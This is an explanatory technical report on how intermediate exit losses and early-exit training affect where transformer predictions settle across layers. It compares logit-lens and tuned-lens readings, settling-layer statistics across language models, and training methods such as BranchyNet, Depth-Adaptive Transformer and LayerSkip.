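# How training with intermediate exit losses changes transformer representations

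## What is an intermediate exit loss, and what does it mean for a prediction to settle?

A transformer is a neural network that passes its input through a stack of layers and makes a prediction at the end. Almost all large language models are transformers that process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token at each position. Developers usually train these models only on the last layer's prediction. An intermediate exit loss is an additional training loss that scores a prediction read from a layer partway up the stack, as if the network ended there. The point where that prediction is read is called an exit.

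Intermediate exit losses are older than the transformer. *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues, 2020) describes their use in image classifiers such as Inception, which had two auxiliary classifiers at roughly one third and two thirds of its depth. These helped the training signal reach the lower layers, and developers could discard them after training. Later designs kept the exits in use so that the network could stop early on easy inputs and save computation.

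Researchers studying how transformers work often look for the layer at which a model's answer first becomes visible. Exit losses may well make the answer visible at an earlier layer, because they train the model to predict from its lower layers. In this report, a model is exit-trained if exit losses have updated its own layers, and ordinary if it was trained only with a loss on its last layer's prediction.

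### Hidden states and the output head

Inside a transformer each token has a hidden state, a vector of numbers that one layer passes on to the next. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes an update and adds it. In the notation of Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*,

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

where $x_l$ is the state after $l$ layers and $x_0$ is the embedding, the vector with which the token enters the stack. The function $f_l$ is the work of the next layer. It consists of attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text (the formula leaves these out), and a small feed-forward network that treats each position separately. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the last state as a plain sum:

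$$x_L = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_{L-1}(x_{L-1})$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this running total, the residual stream, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. All the states therefore have the same length, so any function that accepts $x_L$ also accepts $x_3$.

The output head, written $g$, turns the last state into a prediction. It normalises the vector, then applies a linear map that gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. An image classifier works the same way, except that the scores belong to classes instead of tokens.

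Cross-entropy measures how good the model's probabilities are. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives the correct token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at three successive positions, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their mean is 1.39. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the mean loss, which is 4 in this example. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

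### From one loss to several

The ordinary training loss for a token whose correct successor is $y$ has a single term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} = \mathrm{CE}(g(x_L),\, y)$$

The joint loss keeps that term and adds one for each exit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \mathrm{CE}(g(x_L),\, y) + \sum_{k \in K} w_k \,\mathrm{CE}(g_k(x_k),\, y)$$

Here $K$ is the set of depths that have an exit, $g_k$ is the head at depth $k$, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much that exit counts toward the total loss. The target $y$ is the same in every term, so even an exit after layer 2 is trained to produce the full answer, not a simpler intermediate result.

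This weighted-sum form has changed little over a decade. Inception gave its auxiliary terms a weight of 0.3. *EE-LLM* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used a weighted sum for large language models and let the user choose the weights. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gave all intermediate terms one common weight between 0 and 1. The heads vary more. Some designs give each exit a separate head, while *Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) and LayerSkip use one head shared by every layer. LayerSkip also combines the exit loss with random skipping of layers during training.

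Training adjusts parameters along the gradient, the direction in which a small change alters the loss fastest. As Chen and colleagues point out, the loss at an exit has a gradient of exactly zero for every layer above it, because those layers took no part in the prediction. In a six-layer model with exits after layers 2 and 4, the terms reach the following parameters:

| Term of the loss | Layers it can update | Head it can update |
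|---|---|---|
| Exit after layer 2 | 1 and 2 | $g_2$, or the shared $g$ |
| Exit after layer 4 | 1 to 4 | $g_4$, or the shared $g$ |
| Final prediction | 1 to 6 | $g$ |

Layers 1 and 2 therefore receive gradients from three losses, while layers 5 and 6 receive them from only one. If the exits share a head, that head receives the sum of all three gradients. The exit losses still affect the top layers indirectly, because they change the lower layers. The top layers therefore have to learn to work with different input states than they would receive in an ordinary model.

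### When a prediction settles

Since a head can read any hidden state, every layer has a top prediction, the token to which the head gives the highest score there. Suppose that a six-layer model completes the phrase "She poured the tea into the", with these top predictions:

| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction | same | cup | pot | cup | cup | cup |

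The final answer is "cup". Its first-match layer is 2, the first layer whose top prediction equals the final one. Its settling layer is 4, the first layer from which the top prediction equals the final one and stays so to the end. The "pot" at layer 3 accounts for the difference. With $\hat{y}^{(l)}$ for the top prediction after layer $l$, the two definitions are

$$\text{first match} = \min\{\,l : \hat{y}^{(l)} = \hat{y}^{(L)}\,\}$$

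$$\text{settling} = \min\{\,l : \hat{y}^{(k)} = \hat{y}^{(L)} \text{ for all } k \ge l\,\}$$

The first-match layer can never be later than the settling layer, but it can be much earlier. Elhoushi and colleagues followed a 32-layer Llama model as it completed a Python function. At one position the token "range" was the top prediction as early as layer 7, lost the top position between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. Its first-match layer is therefore in the first quarter of the network, while its settling layer is in the last. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that about 16 per cent of predictions by TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies rows of tables, reached the final class, switched to another class and then switched back.

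Settling has several names in the literature. Gong and colleagues call the layer where it happens the stabilisation depth, and Jiang and colleagues use the older term "saturation event". *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) uses "prediction depth", which it credits to 2021 work on image classifiers by Baldock and colleagues. Its definition also requires the prediction to differ from the previous layer's, but this is already true of the first layer in any unbroken run of the same prediction, unless the run starts at the bottom layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses a looser measure, the last layer at which the token the model finally predicts crosses a chosen rank, such as the top ten. This measure is looser because a token may stay among the leading candidates long before it ranks first for good.

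The settling layer can be identified only after all the layers have run, so a system that stops early has to guess whether the current top prediction will last. The definition compares each layer's prediction with the model's final answer rather than the correct one, so a model can settle early on a mistake. It also considers only which token ranks first. The probability of "cup" might rise from 0.3 at layer 4 to 0.9 at layer 6, greatly reducing cross-entropy, while the settling layer stayed at 4. In TabPFN-3, the hidden states kept changing substantially after the predicted class had stabilised, and some of the largest changes came near the output. An early settling layer is therefore weak evidence that the later layers do nothing.

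### The logit lens and the trained probe

In an ordinary model the intermediate layers have no heads, so a researcher who wants a prediction from layer 3 has to supply one. The simplest choice is the logit lens, which computes $g(x_3)$ by applying the model's final head to the intermediate state, with no further training. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show that this is equivalent to setting the updates of all later layers to zero.

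The alternative is a trained probe, a small map fitted to a frozen model. In the tuned lens, the version that Belrose and colleagues propose, the reading at layer $l$ is

$$g(A_l x_l + b_l)$$

where the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ are specific to the layer. They learn to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's own final probabilities. The model itself does not change.

The two readings can disagree because a state may contain the answer in a form that the final head cannot read. Suppose a state has only two numbers, and the head uses the first as the score for "cup" and the second as the score for "pot". Layer 3 stores the evidence for "cup" in the second number, and a later layer swaps the two. If the state after layer 3 is (1, 3), the logit lens predicts "pot", while a probe that has learned to swap the numbers predicts "cup" from the same state.

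Real models show this kind of mismatch. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistical structure of hidden states drifts from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the end. They also argue that later layers may make updates whose average is far from zero, which the logit lens leaves out and $b_l$ can restore. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it favoured some tokens so strongly that its average output differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, two Pythia models of very different size differed by less than 0.01 bits. A prediction may therefore seem to settle late under the logit lens because the final head decodes the earlier states poorly.

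A probe can also err in the other direction, by computing an answer that the layer itself had not reached. The tuned lens uses an affine map and is trained to match the model's output rather than the correct token, which limits this risk but does not remove it. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers do not necessarily use the information a probe can decode. They also stress that the tuned lens may hide intermediate steps, because its training pulls every reading towards the final prediction.

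The layer at which a prediction appears to settle can depend heavily on how the intermediate states are read. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) read each state through the model's own remaining layers, but restricted how often information could pass between positions. In two language models, these readings agreed with the final top token over roughly the last four fifths of the layers, on average. Readings from the logit lens and another fixed map agreed over at most the last 11 per cent. Some of that gap comes from the method itself, because a reading that runs much of the remaining computation will come close to the final answer, and without any restriction it would equal the output at every layer. Still, a settling layer describes a model together with a way of reading it, so a comparison between two models means little unless the reading is the same, or at least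 equally well suited to both.

### Joint, disjoint and mixed training

Exits can also enter training at different times. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three regimes. In joint training, the layers and exits learn together from the start under the joint loss. In disjoint training, developers first train the layers on the final prediction alone, then freeze them and train only the exit heads. Mixed training starts the same way, but developers then train the whole network under the joint loss.

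Joint and mixed training produce an exit-trained model because both change the layers. Disjoint training leaves the layers exactly as the ordinary loss made them, so its exits are in effect trained probes on an ordinary model. Mixed training also allows a direct comparison of the same model before and after the exit losses are applied. In LayerSkip, Elhoushi and colleagues used both joint and mixed training, applying their method to models trained from scratch and to models that had already finished ordinary training.

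In an ordinary model, no term of the loss rewards a readable answer at layer 10, so if the answer settles there anyway, we learn something about how such models come to organise their computation. In a model trained with an exit at layer 10, the loss penalises the lack of a readable answer there, so finding one may show little more than that the training worked. It does show that ten layers of this architecture can produce the answer, but an ordinary model may use the same ten layers differently, so the result may not apply to models trained without exits.

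## How do predictions settle in a transformer trained only on its last layer?

Even without exit losses, readable predictions often appear at intermediate layers. The logit lens was introduced in a 2020 blog post about GPT-2, where its readings usually came close to the final prediction well before the last layer in the examples shown. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* credits the post with the idea that a model starts from a rough guess and refines it, but notes that the post gave no quantitative evidence for this.

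Counts came two years later. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for saturation events, which mark the settling layer as read with the logit lens. They used 10,000 examples of Wikipedia text and two models, a 24-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Grouping their layer-by-layer percentages into quarters of each model's depth gives the following picture:

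| Where the prediction settled | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the layers | 6% | 29% |
| Second quarter | 6% | 7% |
| Third quarter | 15% | 19% |
| Last quarter | 73% | 46% |
| Last layer alone | 34% | 15% |

From these percentages, the mean settling layer is 19.7 of 24 in GPT-2 and 9.9 of 16 in WikiLM. A system given every settling layer in advance could skip about 18 per cent of GPT-2's layers and 38 per cent of WikiLM's. Geva and colleagues built a working exit rule for WikiLM, where the possible saving was larger. At each layer, the rule compared the most active parts of the feed-forward network with those active in past saturation events. It reproduced the final prediction 94.1 per cent of the time and saved 20 per cent of the computation, roughly half of the possible saving.

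The same experiments give some idea of how a token reaches the top. A feed-forward network adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the hidden state. If we leave out normalisation, adding one of these vectors changes the probability of a token $w$ as follows:

$$p(w \mid x + m_i v_i) \;\propto\; \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $e_w$ is the part of the output head that scores $w$, $v_i$ is the fixed vector and $m_i$ is its weight for the current input. The product $m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i$ measures how strongly one vector promotes or suppresses one token. Geva and colleagues scored the ten most influential vectors in each update. In GPT-2, the highest of the ten scores averaged 8.5 for tokens that had just taken the top place permanently and 4.0 for tokens that had just lost it. The mean score of the losing tokens was close to zero. A leading token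 therefore usually loses its place because the network promotes another token past it, and only rarely because the network suppresses it. The last few layers were an exception, with some strongly negative scores for the leading token. Many of the vectors involved promoted rare tokens, and Geva and colleagues suggest that these vectors pass on a settled prediction without changing which tokens rank first.

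LayerSkip started from a similar observation. Llama 1 7B reached, lost and regained the token "range" across its layers while completing the first prompt in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Elhoushi and colleagues found that the tokens in this completion needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so even a perfect exit predictor that used no computation itself could save at most about 26 per cent of the computation. Some tokens that look easy to a programmer still needed many layers, such as the word "for" at the start of a loop, which needed all 32.

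All of these results come from one prompt, so the 26 per cent figure is an illustration, not an estimate for Llama 1 or for language models in general. It is also unclear which layer the average counts. Elhoushi and colleagues coloured each generated token by the earliest layer that predicted it, the first-match layer. If the average uses that layer too, the predictions settled after more than 23.45 layers on average.

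### Not yet computed, or not yet readable

All these counts come from the logit lens, so a prediction may appear to settle late either because the model has not yet computed the answer or only because the final head cannot yet decode it. On one passage given to GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32, while the tuned lens gave sensible predictions much earlier. Belrose and colleagues found that tuned-lens predictions tend to converge smoothly on the final distribution, with lower perplexity at each successive layer. Much of the apparently sudden late settling in a model like GPT-Neo is therefore an artifact of the logit lens.

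Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the gap on questions with one-token answers, including multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and yes/no questions (BoolQ). Their method, SimLens, stops the normal computation at a chosen layer and runs only two hidden states through the remaining layers: those of the start token and of the last prompt token, where the model will give its answer. On ARC, using 32-layer models from the first Llama generation, SimLens matched the full model's accuracy by layer 18. The logit lens only began to improve at layer 21 and stayed behind SimLens until layer 28. The gap was wider on BoolQ, where SimLens answered 84.9 per cent of the questions correctly at layer 16 of LLaMA-7B and the logit lens answered none correctly.

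The SimLens result shows that by layer 18 the last position no longer needs most of the question, because the relevant information has already reached it. However, SimLens doesn't read layer 18 directly. The two states still pass through the last 14 layers, which may still have to turn that information into an answer.

A second experiment comes closer to distinguishing the two explanations. Ma and colleagues trained one linear map per layer to approximate SimLens, and these maps also recovered answers at earlier layers than the logit lens and the tuned lens did. Because a linear map can do little computation of its own, this result is better evidence that the answer was already present but unreadable.

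A weakness of trained probes is that they depend on the data used to fit them. A tuned lens that Ma and colleagues trained on ARC reached 70.6 per cent accuracy on ARC but only 52.6 per cent on BoolQ, where SimLens reached 84.9 per cent. If researchers fitted probes for two models on different text, they could easily mistake a difference between the probes for a difference between the models.

The gap was smaller in newer models. On BoolQ, SimLens reached full-depth accuracy three to four layers before the logit lens in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In Qwen2.5 3B, its best reading came four layers earlier on ARC and six layers earlier on BoolQ. Ma and colleagues adapted all five models to these tasks with LoRA, a method that trains small additional weight matrices, so the gap may differ in models generating ordinary text.

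### What the model predicts before it settles

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens to read intermediate predictions in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as they continued Wikipedia passages. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first in more than 75 per cent of cases, compared with about a third at the output. About 80 per cent of these common-token predictions had been replaced by the final layer. Rarer tokens that ranked first after the first layer were almost always replaced too.

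Predicting a common word is sensible when little context is available, but it could also reflect a bias that the lens learned in training. To test this, the researchers retrained the lens so that the most frequent token contributed to its updates a thousand times less often. The token still dominated the early layers' predictions.

In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, the model's final prediction first ranked top around layer 5 on average when it was a determiner such as "the", and closer to layer 20 when it was a noun, verb or adjective. Some of the early matches are lucky, because a layer that predicts "the" by default will be right whenever the final prediction is "the". But the order was the same when measured by the last layer at which the token reached a given rank, so luck cannot explain the whole difference.

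The effect of how hard a token is to predict was clearer in answers to factual questions. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Earlier tokens can make later ones much easier to predict, as "New" does for "York".

In multiple-choice questions, the valid letters rose to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network, and the model chose among them later. An intervention that used no lens supported this division. The researchers took the hidden state from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the insertion came early, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came after the valid options had formed. This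 is stronger evidence than a lens reading alone because the intervention changed the kind of answer the model gave.

### Recent models and the room for early exit

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) applied the logit lens to six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters as each continued nine prompts. In five of the six, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B to 85 per cent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. GPT-2's 73 per cent falls within this range, so late settling is not limited to recent models. Most of the models also had a small group of tokens that settled much earlier than the rest.

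Llama 3.1 8B was the only base model in the comparison, meaning it had no further training after learning to predict text. This may be why its predictions settled earlier, but its repetitive output may also have contributed. In one run of 2,048 tokens, it fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens, and looping text is easy to predict. Repetition cannot be the full explanation, though, because gpt-oss-20B was the most repetitive model on one of the nine prompts and its predictions still settled latest overall.

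Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied a looser measure to twelve models from the Qwen2.5 family, including versions trained for long reasoning. They looked for the first layer at which the logit lens's top five tokens overlapped with the final top five by more than 0.3, or about one or two tokens out of five. This layer came 86 to 97 per cent of the way through the network, and its position barely changed with task difficulty or reasoning training. They also measured where the divergence from the final distribution falls to half its maximum, but this was less dependable. For one small model, it gave 75 and 89 per cent of the depth on two tasks and 7 per cent on a third. They acknowledge that their lens measures are somewhat unstable.

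When predictions settle late, a model that exits early can skip few layers. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested this with an oracle, a rule that uses the final output to choose where to exit. The oracle ran every layer, compared each layer's scores for the whole vocabulary with the final scores, and picked the first layer where their similarity passed a threshold. Wei and colleagues chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while keeping the loss of accuracy within about 5 per cent. They also gave each model a suitability score from 0 to 1, which combines the similarity at each layer with the number of layers that an exit there would skip.

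| Model | Layers skipped, general knowledge (MMLU) | Layers skipped, school mathematics (GSM8K) | Suitability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer generations of models offer less room for early exit. This holds for the Llama models, where Llama 2 scores higher than any later version tested, but the Qwen scores rise from 0.36 for Qwen2 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and 0.51 for Qwen3. The evidence about training is more direct. During Pythia-12B's pretraining, the middle layers became less similar to the output. Instruction tuning had a comparable effect on Qwen3-4B, whose intermediate scores match the final ones at a later layer than in the base version.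 This agrees with Hu's results, in which predictions settled earlier in the one base model tested.

The savings in the table are far smaller than the settling layers would suggest. In the dense models Hu studied, the layers above the mean settling layer held 7 to 24 per cent of the parameters. The difference is probably due to the stopping rule. Wei and colleagues had each model always output its top token, so stopping at the first-match layer would have produced exactly the same text. Their oracle stopped only when the scores of the whole vocabulary looked right, which is a much stricter condition. Their percentages are therefore the most that this particular rule can save, and a perfect predictor of the top token could save more.

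The choice of measure also explains why Wei and colleagues rate gpt-oss-20B as the most suitable model for early exit, while Hu found that it settles latest. If "cup" and "pot" score 10 and 9 at one layer and 9 and 10 at the next, the cosine similarity between the two pairs of scores is 180/181, or about 0.99, but the top prediction has changed. Wei and colleagues saw something like this in gpt-oss-20B, where the overall scores stayed similar across layers while the set of leading candidates fluctuated. Both findings can therefore be correct, but only Hu's is about the layer at which predictions settle.

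### Do late layers refine a prediction or change it?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how far this altered what each later layer added to the hidden state:

$$\frac{\lVert (x_{l+1} - x_l) - (\bar{x}_{l+1} - \bar{x}_l) \rVert}{\lVert x_{l+1} - x_l \rVert}$$

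The states with a bar come from the run that skips the earlier layer. A value near zero means that layer $l$ contributes almost the same thing whether or not the earlier layer runs.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly affected the layers above it. Skipping one in the second half affected them much less and hardly changed how the model processed later tokens, but it changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half refines the current prediction rather than computing intermediate results for other layers to use.

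In GPT-2, nearly three quarters of predictions settled in the last quarter of the layers, and in most of the models Hu tested more than half did, so "refine" does not mean that the top token is already fixed at the halfway point. Some of these late changes may appear only because the logit lens decodes earlier states inaccurately, but the intervention on multiple-choice questions suggests that late layers do affect the model's answer. Late layers can also make predictions less accurate. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which models saw misleading examples in the prompt, and the accuracy of the intermediate predictions peaked partway up the network and then fell.

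Late layers also keep changing the ranking of other tokens after the top token has settled. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, found that the second-ranked token settles next, then the third, and so on, in language, vision and speech models. They explain this as a series of separate tasks, with the network settling one rank before moving on to the next. However, the same order appeared in untrained transformers, so training does not create it. The order may arise partly because a token with a large lead is harder to overtake, so its rank tends to settle sooner.

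Researchers disagree about whether harder material takes more layers. Csordás and colleagues found that the model used no more depth for harder mathematics problems or for factual questions with more reasoning steps. Hu and colleagues also found no increase. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports the opposite, with function words settling in earlier layers than content words, and the first token of a fact settling in a later layer than the tokens that follow it.

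The disagreement comes partly from what the researchers compared. Hard and easy mathematics problems both contain many predictable words and symbols, so an average over whole problems can hide large differences between tokens. The researchers also used different measures. Csordás and colleagues measured how much each layer affected later computation, and that effect can stay the same even when a prediction settles in a later layer.

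*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) calls a token "deep-thinking" if its full predicted distribution gets close to the final one only in the deepest layers, and measures the share of such tokens in a response. According to Hu, this share correlates positively with accuracy in gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models. That fits the idea that extra depth helps with some tokens, but the correlation does not establish that the later layers caused the better answers.

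A smaller experiment by Csordás and colleagues suggests that depth use also depends on the training objective. They trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, some to predict both the question and the answer, others only the answer. All of these models used more layers for later steps of a calculation, which a pretrained Llama model that the team had fine-tuned did not do in most examples. The models trained to predict only the answer used more of their layers while processing it, possibly because they devoted no capacity to unpredictable text.

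## How are exit losses built into training?

Developers who add exit losses choose which layers get a loss, which output head to use at those layers, how much each loss counts, and whether to start from random or trained weights. The usual choices have changed as the purpose of the losses shifted from making training easier to letting the network stop at an earlier layer.

### Losses that help the lower layers learn

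Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, attached a classifier to every hidden layer of an image-recognition network, partly to counter vanishing gradients. The gradient for a low layer passes back through every layer above it, and each rescales it. If ten layers each halve the gradient, only about a thousandth of it reaches the bottom. A loss on a hidden layer gives the gradient a much shorter path to the layers just below. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, recall that in 2013 it was still unclear how to make networks deeper effectively.

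Their loss has a feature that most later methods dropped. In simplified form, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{final}} + \sum_{k} \alpha_k \max(0,\ \ell_k - \gamma)$$

where $\ell_k$ is the loss of the classifier at hidden layer $k$, including a penalty on the size of the classifier's own weights, and $\alpha_k$ sets its importance. The threshold $\gamma$ is the level at which a hidden layer is good enough. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, a classifier with a loss of 0.5 adds 0.3 to the total, before weighting. Once its loss falls to 0.2, it adds nothing and has no gradient. Lee and colleagues could also shrink $\alpha_k$ steadily to zero during training. In both cases the hidden losses guide the early part of training and then leave the final loss in charge. The network's predictions still come from its last layer, so the extra classifiers have no use once training ends.

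On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the hidden losses reduced the test error from 0.50 to 0.39 per cent with one type of classifier and from 0.56 to 0.51 per cent with another. The test set has 10,000 images, so these gains amount to 11 and 5 fewer misclassified images. Training error came close to zero with and without the hidden losses, which suggests that they mainly helped the network generalise to new images.

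Lee and colleagues also argued that the goals for the hidden layers and the final layer are compatible. If layer 3 already classifies well, every later layer can copy its input, and the last layer will classify equally well. A hidden layer that classifies well therefore does not rule out a good final prediction. The best final prediction might still need lower layers that classify poorly on their own, a concern they acknowledged and relied on their experiments to answer. Their proof that the extra losses speed up training assumes that both goals share the same best solution, and they call the analysis "somewhat loose".

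In later work on image networks, *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) used a gradient-based rule to decide where to add a loss, instead of adding one after every layer. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that simple classifiers attached directly to hidden layers can make very deep image networks less accurate.

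The original reason for exit losses is much weaker in a transformer. Each layer adds its update to the existing state, so part of the gradient passes back through the addition unchanged, however many layers there are. Exit losses became useful in transformers mainly because they train intermediate layers to produce predictions that a system can use before the last layer.

### Exits that stay in the network

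Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, kept the exits after training. An input leaves at the first exit where the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

falls below a chosen threshold. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely. In the BranchyNet version of LeNet, a small network for recognising digits, 94 per cent of images left at the first exit. The network ran 5.4 times as fast on an ordinary processor, with no loss of accuracy.

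A BranchyNet exit can contain several layers of its own. Teerapittayanon and colleagues added branches to a 110-layer ResNet after layers 2 and 37. The first branch has three convolutional layers before its classifier, and the second has two. A correct answer from such a branch is weaker evidence about the main network than one from a linear head, because the branch's own layers may have done some of the computation.

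The exits also affected the main network. When Teerapittayanon and colleagues added more layers to an early branch, the accuracy of the last exit first improved and then fell. In a two-exit version of AlexNet, they found that giving the first exit a weight of 1.0 and the last a weight of 0.3 raised classification accuracy by 1 per cent compared with equal weights. They attribute the gain to regularisation, in which an early exit limits how closely the network can fit peculiarities of its training data.

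They started from networks that had already learned the task, then trained the layers and branches together (mixed training, as described above). Starting from trained networks gave accuracies several per cent higher than starting from random weights. They also found joint optimisation much better than an earlier method, Conditional Deep Learning, which added linear classifiers one at a time without also training the original network.

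### Exits in text generation

In text generation, a token that exits early lacks the higher-layer states that later tokens may need for attention, a problem image classifiers do not have. For example, if the first token of a sentence exits after layer 2 and the second continues to layer 5, attention at layer 5 needs the first token's state from layer 4, which the model never computed. *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (Elbayad, Gu and colleagues, 2019) copies the token's last computed state to the higher layers, and each layer still applies its own attention weights to the copy.

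Their translation model had an encoder that read the whole source sentence and a six-layer decoder that wrote the translation, with an exit after each decoder layer. They compared two ways of training the exits.

In aligned training, the model computes all six layers for every token, and every exit has a loss. Attention always has the states it needs, so the model is never trained with copied states. The loss is the joint loss given earlier, with the six exit weights scaled to sum to one.

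The other method draws a random exit for each token and trains the model on the resulting mixture of real and copied states. If the exits drawn for three tokens are 2, 5 and 3, the loss scores one prediction per token, each at that token's exit. Training repeats this for $M$ random exit sequences and averages the losses. Elbayad and colleagues call this "mixed training", but it is unrelated to the mixed regime described earlier, so it is called sampled-exit training here. Their "aligned training" also differs from the later method of that name by Jiang and colleagues.

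Sampled-exit training resembles actual use more closely, but aligned training performed better. The scores below are for German-to-English translation and use BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Always exit after layer 1 | Always after layer 3 | Always after layer 6 | Random exit for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ordinary models of each depth | 34.2 | 35.6 | 35.9 | not applicable |
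| Aligned | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 35.5 |
| Sampled exits, $M=1$ | 32.9 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.1 |
| Sampled exits, $M=6$ | 34.2 | 35.8 | 35.9 | 35.3 |

The fairest comparison is between aligned training and sampling with $M=6$, because both apply six losses to each token. The aligned model scored slightly higher even when each token used a random exit, which only the sampled-exit model was trained on. Elbayad and colleagues suspect this is because residual connections carry features from lower layers upwards, making a copied state resemble the missing one.

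These scores come from validation data. On the test set, the aligned model led the ordinary six-layer model by 0.1 points instead of 0.3, which is too little to show that exit losses improve the full model. Aligned training also took less computation than sampling, because it needs one pass through the network for all six losses instead of $M$ passes. In the larger English–French experiment, training with six exits took only about 1 per cent longer than training with one.

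Elbayad and colleagues also tested five sets of weights. Equal weights gave 34.1 at the first exit and 36.2 at the last. Weights that rose in proportion to depth gave 32.2 and 36.3, and weights that fell with depth gave 34.7 and 35.8. The weights therefore affected early exits far more than the last one, which scored almost as well with equal weights as with weights that rose with depth.

Weighting the exit losses equally still gives the layers unequal influence, since the first layer affects all six losses and the last layer only one. Elbayad and colleagues tried to correct this by enlarging the gradient that each layer received from its own exit. The strongest correction raised the first exit's score to 34.9 but lowered the last exit's to 35.3, so they decided not to adjust the gradients.

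Elbayad and colleagues gave each exit in their German–English model its own head, but used one shared head for all the exits in their English–French model. The models also differed in size and training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of sharing a head. After training the exits for 50,000 steps, they added small classifiers that learned when to stop. The best German–English system used an average of 1.42 of its six decoder layers per token and translated about as well as the ordinary model.

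### How LayerSkip drops layers

In LayerSkip's layer dropout, Elhoushi and colleagues randomly switch off a layer's whole update during training, so that the state passes through the layer unchanged. At training step $t$, this happens to layer $l$ with probability $p_{l,t}$. The model makes a separate draw for each training example, so one example may skip a layer that another uses. The dropout rate depends on both depth and time:

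$$p_{l,t} = S(t)\,D(l)\,p_{\max}, \qquad D(l) = e^{\frac{l \ln 2}{L-1}} - 1 = 2^{\frac{l}{L-1}} - 1$$

LayerSkip numbers the layers from 0 to $L-1$. The depth factor $D(l)$ rises from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, so the model always uses its first layer and skips its last layer most often. In a 32-layer model with $p_{\max} = 0.1$, the rate at mid-depth, the layer with index 15, is

$$0.1 \times \left(2^{15/31} - 1\right) \approx 0.040$$

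or about 4 per cent. On average, the model skips 1.4 of its 32 layers. Elhoushi and colleagues found that rates rising with depth gave a lower training loss than a constant rate with the same average.

The time factor $S(t)$ depends on the starting point. For a model that has already had ordinary training, it is always 1. For a model trained from scratch, it follows the same curve as the depth factor and rises from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last:

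$$S(t) = 2^{\frac{t}{T-1}} - 1$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps. Halfway through training, every rate is still only about 41 per cent of its final value.

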